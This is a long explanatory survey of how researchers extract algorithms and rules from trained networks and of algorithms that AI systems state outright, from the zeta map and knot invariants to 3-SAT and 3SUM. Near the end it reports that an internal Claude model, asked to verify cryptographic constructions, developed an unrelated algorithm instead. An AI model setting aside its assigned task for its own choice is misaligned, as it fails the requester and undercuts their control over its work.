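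Even at its best, spectral line navigation has no obvious practical use. Breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start one step at a time, always finds a shortest path in graphs like these and looks at each edge only once or twice. Spectral line navigation computes eigenvectors of a matrix with a row for every edge and still sometimes fails. Cohen and colleagues did not compare running times.

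The researchers believe their path-finding method is the first to use the Laplacian of the line graph, and they name two close precedents. Steinerberger published a shortest-path method based on the ordinary Laplacian in 2020. In 2024 Khona and colleagues found that a transformer trained on another kind of graph moves towards its target through a space of nodes instead of edges. Spectral line navigation is probably new in a narrow sense, as another procedure for a solved task. If the network does something else, the procedure will work just as well, but the researchers will have invented it rather than found it in the network.

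### Networks that learned known methods

Researchers have better causal evidence for a path-finding algorithm that people already knew. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the estimated distance d from a starting node to every other node:

d(v) ← the smallest value of d(u) + length(u, v) over all neighbours u

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) searched for this algorithm in a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each node and updates it from the vectors of its neighbours. Its automatic method found a circuit of ten weights among 18,240 connections. The circuit alone had an error score of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578, and removing it raised the network's error to more than 21,000.

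This experiment tested the search method on a network whose algorithm was already known. The network's design included taking the smallest value over neighbours, and earlier researchers had proved that this design and training would lead to Bellman–Ford. When He and colleagues trained a network to also report which nodes could be reached from the start, they unexpectedly found that it checked whether its own distance estimate was below a threshold, rather than learning a separate search. It answered every test question about reachability correctly, so its answers alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

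Researchers asked whether networks find new optimisation methods before they studied transformers this way. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied recurrent networks trained to adjust the parameters of other models. These *learned optimisers* outperformed well-tuned standard methods on all four tasks tested, on the measure they were trained for.

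Most of their techniques were familiar. They used momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, and limited the effect of very large gradients. Some also varied the step size on a schedule. In some cases, the momentum strength exactly matched the best value the researchers had found by tuning the standard method.

The learned optimisers take smaller steps after large gradients, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the way they do this new. Standard methods get the same effect by keeping a running total or average of past gradients. In the learned optimisers, large gradients instead push the hidden state towards regions where the network responds less strongly to its input. The researchers could not explain how all the techniques fit together, so they recovered parts of an optimiser but not a complete procedure.

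In October 2026 Cai and Cao, in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, reported a transformer that improved on its teacher. They first trained it to imitate gradient descent on regression problems, writing out its estimate w of the regression weights at every step. They then trained it on the true weights instead. It learned to approximate the heavy-ball method, a form of momentum that dates from 1964:

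wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ × gradient + βₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

The training included no examples of this method. In the experiments, the transformer closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method and converged faster than gradient descent. A transformer trained only on the first stage did about as well as its teacher.

Cai and Cao's proof also suggests why the transformer learned a known method. It can build its estimates only by repeatedly multiplying by the data and adding up the results. On random problems of the kind they used, the heavy-ball method with the best coefficients is the most accurate such procedure for a given number of steps. Training the transformer for accuracy therefore pushes it towards that method.

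## A new algorithm for a map between lattice paths

In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) derive a new algorithm from a transformer and prove it correct for inputs of any length. It computes the zeta map, which turns one path on a grid into another. They first described the algorithm in November 2025, in *From Black Box to Bijection*.

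### Dyck paths and the zeta map

A Dyck path goes from the bottom-left corner of an n-by-n grid to the top-right corner. Each step goes up or right, and the path never drops below the diagonal between the two corners. If 1 stands for an up step and 0 for a right step, the five Dyck paths for n = 3 are 111000, 110100, 110010, 101100 and 101010. The number n is the path's *semilength*.

The *level* of a step is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s up to and including that step. For 110100, the levels are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

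One standard method for the zeta map uses the *area sequence*, which lists how many full squares lie between the path and the diagonal in each row, starting from the bottom. For 110100, it is 0, 1, 1. For each k from 0 upwards, the method scans this sequence from left to right, writing 0 for every k − 1 and 1 for every k:

| k | Numbers found | Written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 011 |
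| 2 | 1, 1 | 00 |

The zeta map therefore sends 110100 to 101100. It is a bijection, so every Dyck path is the image of exactly one Dyck path.

Mathematicians use the map to explain why two formulas agree. The q,t-Catalan numbers are polynomials that come from algebra, and each formula builds them by adding one term for every Dyck path:

sum of q^area · t^bounce = sum of q^dinv · t^area

The area is the sum of the area sequence. Dinv is the number of pairs of rows in which the lower row's number equals the upper row's number or is one larger. For the bounce, a ball travels up from the bottom-left corner, turns right when it meets the start of a right step, and turns up again at the diagonal. The bounce is the sum of n − j over all heights j at which the ball reaches the diagonal.

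The path 110100 has dinv 1 and area 2, so it contributes qt² to the second sum. Its image, 101100, has area 1 and bounce 2, so it contributes the same term to the first sum. The zeta map matches all the terms in this way.

Mathematicians already had several algorithms for the map or its inverse. *Sweep maps* (Armstrong, Loehr and Warrington, 2014) unified many of them as ways of sorting a path's steps by level. *A description of the Zeta map on Dyck paths area sequences* (Pons, 2022) computes the inverse by inserting numbers into an area sequence one at a time.

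Pons found that method while looking for a bijection that exchanges area and dinv. Algebraic proofs show that swapping q and t doesn't change the polynomials, but in a July 2026 talk on *From Black Box to Bijection*, Jackson listed finding an explicit bijection as still an open problem. The researchers chose the zeta map as practice for such problems because they could generate as many examples as they needed and check every answer.

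### A network small enough to inspect

The researchers used transformers with an encoder, which processes the whole input path, and a decoder, which then produces the output path one step at a time. The decoder can copy information from any position in the input through *cross-attention*.

The researchers first trained transformers with four layers each in the encoder and decoder and eight attention heads per layer. These were more than 99% accurate for each semilength from 11 to 16, but this accuracy did not explain how they computed the map. The researchers therefore reduced the network to one encoder layer and one decoder layer, with one head in each attention step. They trained this 339,716-parameter network on all 742,900 paths of semilength 13, and its accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in repeated runs.

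The accuracy does not by itself show that the network learned a rule, because the training data included every path of that length. But the network has fewer than half as many parameters as there are paths, so it is unlikely to have memorised each answer separately.

Huang, Jackson and Lee tracked which input steps the decoder attended to as it produced each output step, and found three patterns:

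- At the start, it attended to steps at the highest levels.
- It paid almost no attention to up steps.
- After attending to a right step, it often moved to the next right step, which is one level lower.

To test the second pattern, they blocked all cross-attention to up steps. Accuracy fell by only about 1.5%, so the decoder hardly needs to read those positions directly. They also trained a probe to predict each step's level from the encoder's activations. The probe was right 84% of the time, and most of its wrong predictions were close to the correct level.

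Researchers could test whether the decoder uses these levels to choose where to attend by changing the level represented at one position and checking whether the decoder visits that position earlier or later.

### The scaffolding map

From these patterns the researchers formulated an algorithm, the *scaffolding map*. It starts at the path's peaks, which are up steps followed immediately by a right step, and uses markers called agents to visit the other steps:

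1. Start at the level of the highest peak.
2. List the peaks at this level and the positions of any agents. Going through the list from right to left, copy the step at each position to the output.
3. Move each agent on a right step one place to the right, and each agent on an up step one place to the left. Remove an agent if this would take it off the path or onto the other kind of step.
4. For each peak at this level, put a new agent on the right step after it. Put another on the step before it if that is an up step.
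5. Go down one level and repeat from step 2 until the output is as long as the input.

On 110100, the peaks are at positions 2 and 4, both at level 2:

| Level | Positions, from right to left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 001 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

The peak at position 4 puts one agent on position 5, and the peak at position 2 puts agents on positions 3 and 1. After level 1, the agent at 5 moves to 6 and the other two cannot move. The output is 110010, which matches the answer in FindStat, an online database of combinatorial maps.

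The area-sequence method gave 101100 for the same path. The two answers are related by a reversal: reading 101100 backwards and exchanging the 0s and 1s gives 110010. Huang, Jackson and Lee proved that this holds for every Dyck path:

scaffolding map = reversal of the zeta map

The reversal comes from the training data. The researchers generated the correct answers with an existing function in the mathematics program SageMath, which measures bounce from the opposite end of the path.

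### From attention patterns to a theorem

The researchers developed the algorithm from hints they found in the network. The scaffolding map visits every up step, whereas the decoder mostly does not use them. The researchers suggest that the network reconstructs the missing information from the right steps, but they do not show how. The agents that move left along the up steps are therefore part of the researchers' algorithm, with no clear counterpart in the network.

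Huang, Jackson and Lee say the network seems to follow only a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and that even small networks may learn different solutions in different training runs. None of this affects the theorem, because its proof compares the scaffolding map with the area-sequence method level by level and does not refer to the network. Huang (2026), in *From Explicit Algorithm Extraction to Sparse Search*, accordingly describes machine learning as only a "discovery aid".

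### How new the scaffolding map is

The 2026 preprint describes the work as, to the researchers' knowledge, a first example of interpreting a trained network to get a new explicit description of a well-studied combinatorial map. The conference version of *From Black Box to Bijection* (2026) calls the scaffolding map the first new algorithm with sequential output found by interpreting a network for a mathematical problem. The restriction to sequential output excludes the pizza algorithm, which produces a single number. Spectral line navigation (2025) produces its answer one node at a time, but its link to the network is weaker.

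A more serious difficulty is that the scaffolding map performs a known sort. Each move takes an agent to a step one level lower, so the list at each stage contains only steps at the current level. It contains all of them, because every run of up steps ends at a peak and every run of right steps begins just after a peak. The algorithm therefore outputs the steps from the highest level to the lowest, and from right to left within each level.

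The basic sweep map that Armstrong and colleagues defined in 2014 visits the steps of a Dyck path in this order. They proved that it gives the same result as the area-sequence method, up to the same reversal, so the new theorem follows from theirs in a few lines.

Huang, Jackson and Lee acknowledge that their algorithm resembles sweep maps, which they treat as methods for the inverse zeta map. The version they compare with starts by reversing the path. They say their own algorithm differs because it uses the symmetry around peaks. It does find the steps at each level differently, by walking outwards from the peaks instead of scanning the whole path, but it copies the same steps in the same order.

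Huang's talk also describes the algorithm as the first for the zeta map that does not rely directly on the area sequence. The sweep map does not use the area sequence either, and *Sweeping up Zeta* (2015) defines the zeta map as a kind of sweep.

The scaffolding map is therefore closer to a rediscovery than to a new procedure, although its description in terms of peaks appears to be new. The case is still good evidence that people can derive an exact algorithm from a network's attention patterns, but weaker evidence that doing so gives them algorithms they would not otherwise have had.

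Finding the bijection that exchanges area and dinv would be a larger advance, but the same approach does not apply directly because nobody has the correct answers to train on. Many bijections exchange the two quantities (for semilength 8, their number has 435 digits), and most of them probably follow no simple rule.

### Transformers that learn Collatz steps

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) worked out much of what their transformers had learned without examining weights or activations. They studied the Collatz sequence, in which an even number c is followed by c/2 and an odd number c by (3c + 1)/2. The Collatz conjecture is that every such sequence eventually reaches 1.

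Their networks had to predict the result of a *long step*. Starting from an odd number n, a long step applies the odd rule k times, until the result is even, and then halves it k′ times, until it is odd again:

result = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

For example, 53 becomes 80, then 40, 20, 10 and finally 5, so k is 1 and k′ is 4.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, each with its inputs and outputs written in a different base, from 2 to 57. The best were 99.7% accurate, while the base-3 network reached only 25%. As training continued, accuracy jumped between levels that were nearly the same in every base, such as 25%, 37%, 55% and 71%.

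To find out why, the researchers grouped the test numbers by their last few binary digits. For each sufficiently long ending, a network was either almost always right or almost always wrong. The base-11 network, for instance, had learned only the numbers ending in 001, for which k and k′ are both 1, and those ending in 1011, for which k is 2 and k′ is 1. These two groups make up 25% and 12.5% of odd numbers, which accounts for the network's accuracy of 37%.

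The mistakes also followed rules. In odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the correct answer multiplied by a small power of two, because the network had stopped halving too soon. The base-27 network had learned to halve up to three times when k was 1, so by this rule it would give 10 for 53. When k exceeded the largest value a network had learned, the network usually calculated as if k were that value and k′ were 1. Such rules explained more than 99% of predictions for values of k that a network had learned, and 85% to 95% for larger values.

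The networks had therefore learned the arithmetic but not a general way to work out how many times to repeat it. Charton and Narayanan call this a full account of the algorithms, but it leaves out how the networks identify which case applies. This is especially puzzling in odd bases, where a number's last digits do not determine its binary ending. Most of the separate networks they trained to convert numbers between bases failed.

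The network follows the procedure described by the scaffolding map only loosely. The Collatz rules closely predict the networks' outputs but don't explain how the networks compute them. Both studies led to a theorem. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both k and k′. It was already clear that k is the number of 1s at the end, but the rule for k′ is less obvious.

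When k is 1, the rule compares n in binary with the repeating pattern …010101. The number 53 is 110101 in binary, and its last five digits match the pattern, so k′ is 5 − 1 = 4. For larger k, the patterns are longer, and mathematicians had already seen them in other work on the Collatz sequence.

The theorem is about the problem itself, so it holds whatever the networks do. A later section covers theorems that mathematicians found by measuring which inputs a network relied on. In the Collatz case, the networks' successes and failures suggested where to look, but people could already find k′ by doing the halving.

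## Rules about the world read from scientific networks

The theorem about the scaffolding map holds regardless of how the network computes its answers. Researchers in several sciences have similarly used networks as a source of ideas about their subject. In the best-known cases, they measured which inputs a network relied on, or fitted a formula to its parts, rather than recovering a circuit. They then tested the resulting rule without the network.

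### A knot's signature and its geometry

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent or stretched without being cut. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number computed from a surface whose edge is the knot. Other invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved shape, and the volume of that space is one such invariant. Mathematicians knew of little connection between the geometric invariants and those like the signature.

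Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance, so some connection had to exist. To find it, they used input attribution, which estimates how much each input affects the result:

importance of input i = average of |∂(loss) / ∂xᵢ|

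A network given only the three inputs that stood out did about as well. These inputs describe two loops on a tube around the knot: μ goes once round the strand, and λ runs along it. The mathematicians in the team treated both loops as complex numbers and defined the knot's *natural slope* as the real part of λ/μ. The slope measures how far λ twists round the strand relative to a path that leaves μ at right angles and runs straight along the tube until it meets μ again.

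They conjectured that the signature σ is about half the slope, with an error limited by the volume. The conjecture held for several million knots, but they then constructed counterexamples. A corrected version also uses the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its narrowest. For some constant c, they proved that every knot K with this kind of geometry satisfies

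|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · volume(K) / injectivity radius(K)³

Attribution narrowed the search to three numbers. People combined them into the slope, found where the first conjecture failed, and proved the second.

### Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

Davies and colleagues also studied Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which assign a polynomial to certain pairs of permutations and are important in the study of symmetry. The *Bruhat order* ranks permutations, and swapping two entries moves a permutation up if the larger entry now comes first. For example, 123 is at the bottom, 213 and 132 are above it, and 321 is at the top. All the permutations between two others form an interval, which can be drawn as a graph with a link between any two that differ by one swap.

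In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently conjectured that the shape of this graph determines the polynomial, even without the permutations' names (the *combinatorial invariance conjecture*). A network trained on the graphs without these names predicted the polynomials well, which suggested that the conjecture was true. Attribution then picked out parts of the graphs where swaps involving the first or last element were unusually common.

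This led the researchers to split each interval into a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and an interval of permutations of one fewer object. In *Towards Combinatorial Invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig Polynomials*, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) derived a new formula for the polynomials from this split. Their way of choosing the split requires knowing which permutation each vertex of the graph represents, but they conjectured that any split of the same general kind would give the correct polynomial. If so, the polynomial could be computed from the graph alone, which would prove the older conjecture for permutations.

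Mathematicians later proved parts of this. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (Barkley and Gaetz, 2024) proved the new conjecture for intervals that start at the identity permutation, a case in which the older conjecture was already known to hold. Two other papers made progress on the older conjecture without hypercubes. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups* (2025) proved it for short intervals, and *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) proved it for one coefficient of the polynomial. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) still described the hypercube approach as very promising.

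In October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript, written by an internal model, with a claimed proof of the whole combinatorial invariance conjecture. Caselli and Marietti (2026) mention it in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* because the conjecture had motivated their own work, but they leave open whether the proof is correct and do not say whether it uses hypercubes. Even if the proof is correct, the 2021 network may have contributed nothing to it. The network did lead to the formula, which is a new way to compute polynomials that mathematicians could already compute step by step.

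### A formula for dark-matter density

Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, looked for a formula rather than a list of important inputs. They used graph networks, which represent objects as nodes. One small network computes a message from each pair of objects, and another combines the sum of an object's messages with that object's properties to make a prediction. Training penalised large messages, so only a few numbers in each message mattered.

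The researchers then applied symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of operations such as addition, division and powers for a short formula that fits the data. Fitting one formula to the messages and another to the final step is much easier than searching for the whole formula at once. In tests on simulated particles, the method recovered known force laws.

They next trained a network on a simulation of the universe to predict how dense the dark matter is around a halo, which is a clump of dark matter. For halo i, with mass Mᵢ and position rᵢ, they obtained

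density ≈ C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)
eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆|rᵢ − rⱼ|)^C₇)

Here density means the excess over the average, and the C's are fitted constants. The second line adds up the neighbouring halos, with nearer ones counting more. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one the researchers designed by hand.

A further test excluded the densest regions from training. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on those regions, while the error of a formula extracted from the network rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was therefore more accurate than the network on the excluded regions. However, those regions came from the same kind of simulation as the training data, so the test does not establish that the formula holds for real dark matter.

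Some networks are designed to make formula fitting easier. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection applies its own adjustable curve to a single number. Researchers can plot each curve and often replace it with a standard function. These networks can even multiply using only sums and curves, since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

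### Spacing rules in DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help control which genes are active. Each recognises a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif, but whether it binds also depends on other motifs nearby. Avsec and colleagues trained a network called BPNet to predict where four of these proteins bind in mouse stem cells from DNA sequence alone (*Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, 2021).

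"Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax" used attribution to score how much each DNA letter contributed to the predictions of BPNet, a network that predicts protein binding from DNA sequence, and grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs. To test how motifs interact, it placed pairs of them at various distances in random DNA and recorded BPNet's predictions. For the protein Nanog, predicted binding rose and fell as the distance between motifs increased, with peaks about every 10.5 letters. DNA makes one full turn in roughly that distance, so the favoured spacings put both motifs on the same side of the helix.

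Some interactions worked in only one direction. A motif for the protein Sox2 increased the predicted binding of Nanog nearby, but a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2. To test this, the researchers used CRISPR to change single letters in the DNA of living cells. Damaging a Sox2 motif reduced the binding of both proteins, while damaging a Nanog motif reduced only Nanog binding. These edits mainly tested the direction of the effect, so the spacing rule has less direct support.

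### A transformer that predicts orbits

In the 17th century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

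The researchers reasoned that how a model generalises from a few examples reveals its assumptions. Under Newton's laws, a system's *state*, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities, determines what happens next. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, and fine-tuned (further trained) the transformer on each. A model that relies on the state should give similar outputs for similar states. The transformer often gave different outputs for similar states, and it often gave similar outputs for states that differed.

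They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five separate samples. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The regression gave a different formula for each sample, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the regression gave Newton's law every time.

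The comparison favours the second model because the strength of the force depends on the planet's mass, which the transformer would struggle to infer from positions. When a planet is much lighter than its star, its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. This difficulty does not explain errors in the force's direction, which is always towards the star.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models learn only what they need to predict the next token. When they took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards.

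### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning the transformer damaged what the test was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer's weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's predictions. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the first probe's accuracy came partly from the transformer's computation.

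Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most and made speed and distance harder to read. The star's mass never varied in the fine-tuning data, which may have caused the model to lose information that was needed elsewhere.

The opposite mistake is also possible. On a simulated supernova, a probe found almost nothing about the gas's energy in the unchanged network, but full fine-tuning cut the average error from about 140% to 18%. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the network the answer.

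Symbolic regression on the probe's readings gave 1/r² plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass. This only partially recovers Newton's law, in which the masses multiply 1/r². The result also does not show that the transformer uses the law, because a representation of a planet's place on its orbit might correlate with force without the model ever computing force.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

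Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training set-up. When coordinates are turned into tokens, the network starts with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the learned token vectors matched the true coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86), which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

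Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as the models predicted further ahead, so the researchers added noise to the training inputs to make the models more robust. They also varied how many past positions a model could use, and trained linear probes for two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
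|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, a model can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With two positions, it has too little information to do that. A standard approximation shows what it needs instead:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

In a circular orbit of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2 and units where the pull at distance r is 1/r², two successive positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line predicts (1.020, 0.199) as the next position. This prediction leaves out gravity, which subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate to give the correct position, (0.980, 0.199).

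The restriction therefore builds in much of Newton's approach. The star had the same mass in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If the mass varied, a model would need at least three positions, the minimum for measuring an acceleration. The models with longer histories also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone does little to favor Newton's method.

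In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that several theories can fit the same data. Training on more varied tasks might favour Newton's theory, since ellipses don't help with chaotic motion.

Other changes help less. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens but measured positions relative to the star and trained the model to predict how its representation of each planet would change. They then fine-tuned it on 25 forces per orbit. The average agreement between predicted and true force directions rose from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect. The predicted forces are still far from Newton's law, and the result comes from a single pretraining run and relies on fine-tuning, the method that Internò and colleagues criticise.

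Christou and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts do not always follow physical laws more closely. Adding a component that computes interactions between pairs of bodies cut the error in predicted positions by about two thirds, but the predicted planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more than before.

### Is interpretation only about the model?

In *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026), Posner, Lei and Schölkopf use the orbit experiment to argue that interpretability is a poor route to scientific discovery. They say that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that a model can learn to predict without containing the world's mechanisms. In that case, better interpretability tools will not find them. They propose building networks out of reusable mechanisms from the start.

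Other evidence comes from biology. Features in protein models match known concepts such as binding sites. In models of single cells, however, attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Such models have also failed to beat simple methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) give further reason for doubt in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They studied AI agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions in simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents that learned from images scored well even though their internal predictions soon went wrong. When they made one kind of agent plan with those predictions alone, its scores fell sharply on two of the three tasks, so other parts of the agent had been compensating for the poor predictions.

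The best answer to Posner and colleagues is to accept that interpretation describes the model, and to treat that description as a hypothesis about the world. The knot theorem has a proof, so it holds whether or not the network computes the slope. Experiments on edited cells showed the effect of Sox2 on Nanog, so that finding doesn't depend on BPNet's inner workings. A network that predicts new data well must have picked up some regularity in that data, and researchers can test whether the regularity is a mechanism or only a correlation, as with genes that are active together.

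This answer is weaker where tests are slow or expensive, because researchers then need to know which hypotheses are worth testing. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa suggests first checking a model on cases where people already know the truth. But a model that passes could still be wrong about the unknown cases, so this check can only help researchers decide what to test first.

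Circuits have played little role so far. Attribution and formula fitting gave results in terms of quantities that scientists had already measured, such as the volume of a knot's surroundings or a halo's mass, so scientists could test the results directly. Posner and colleagues review no case in which a circuit revealed a new mechanism that an experiment then confirmed. The closest results, the features in protein models, mostly matched concepts that biologists already had.

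Studying a network's circuits could still reveal useful quantities that the network computes but that are not among its inputs. Attribution cannot do this because it only ranks the inputs that researchers supply, and in the knot project people had to invent the slope themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot do this either, because a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for.

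## Algorithms that AI systems state outright

In the cases so far, people had to work out an algorithm from a network that only performed a task. Other AI systems output algorithms as formulas, code or proofs. People can read, test and improve these algorithms without examining the network.

### Matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

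S₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
S₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Multiplying out the brackets shows that their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method also works on larger matrices, block by block. It multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^2.807 steps instead of n³. For 4-by-4 matrices, it uses 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices from 49 to 47 in arithmetic modulo 2. It treated the search for a method as a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. Its network learned this game much as AlphaZero learned chess. In AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs go on to the next round.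 AlphaEvolve found a method for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48 multiplications.

For very large matrices, researchers had already found methods with much lower exponents than Strassen's. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, lists the records. People had reached 2.371339 by 2024. An AI-based optimiser from Google DeepMind lowered this to 2.371177 in August 2026, and OpenAI reached 2.25 two months later.

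In November OpenAI also proved that this exponent is the best possible for methods built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, since any such method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it had never occurred to him that a proof of optimality was possible.

### 3-SAT

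A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one must hold. The task is to determine whether some assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. As of August 2026, the best general method took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 2^(0.39n), according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

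Most theorists believed that improvements could lower the 0.39 but not make it shrink towards zero as n grows. This belief, the exponential time hypothesis, dates from 1999. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is

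2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Both companies also wrote versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

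Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm starts to improve on trying every assignment. This happens at 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), a figure OpenAI's paper does not give. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search. Szeider also confirmed that the statement OpenAI had checked in Lean was the intended one, with a slightly weaker bound. A person needs to check this because Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement has the intended meaning.

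### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a graph of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively, and for decades researchers had improved on them only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch published a two-year-old note that cites this lack of progress in support of the common belief that no substantially faster methods exist.

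*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths, using a triangle-counting algorithm that Claude discovered. Suppose there are two large groups, A and B, of N points each, and a small group C of D points. A matrix X records which points in A are linked to which points in C, and Y does the same for C and B. The entry of XY for a pair (a, b) is then the number of points in C linked to both, which is the number of triangles the pair forms with C. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems like this, in which only some of the pairs matter.

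The algorithm computes the entries for those pairs as follows:

1. Cut X and Y into blocks, and multiply many pairs of blocks at once with a formula that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The formula computes two small matrix products using ten multiplications. Like Strassen's, it can be applied again to its own parts, so the calculation branches like a tree.
2. Compute the sums that depend on X alone, or on Y alone, only once and reuse them.
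3. Follow a branch only if it leads to an entry that is needed.

The third step is the new idea. It saves work because each needed entry shares all but one of its multiplications with many other entries. If N²/√D entries are needed, computing them one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing all of XY takes slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per entry of XY.

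Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed this algorithm instead, using 16 million output tokens and no human input. The two researchers then simplified its presentation, replaced one part of the argument with known results, and derived a version that looks up single entries on demand. Claude later checked the main theorems in Lean.

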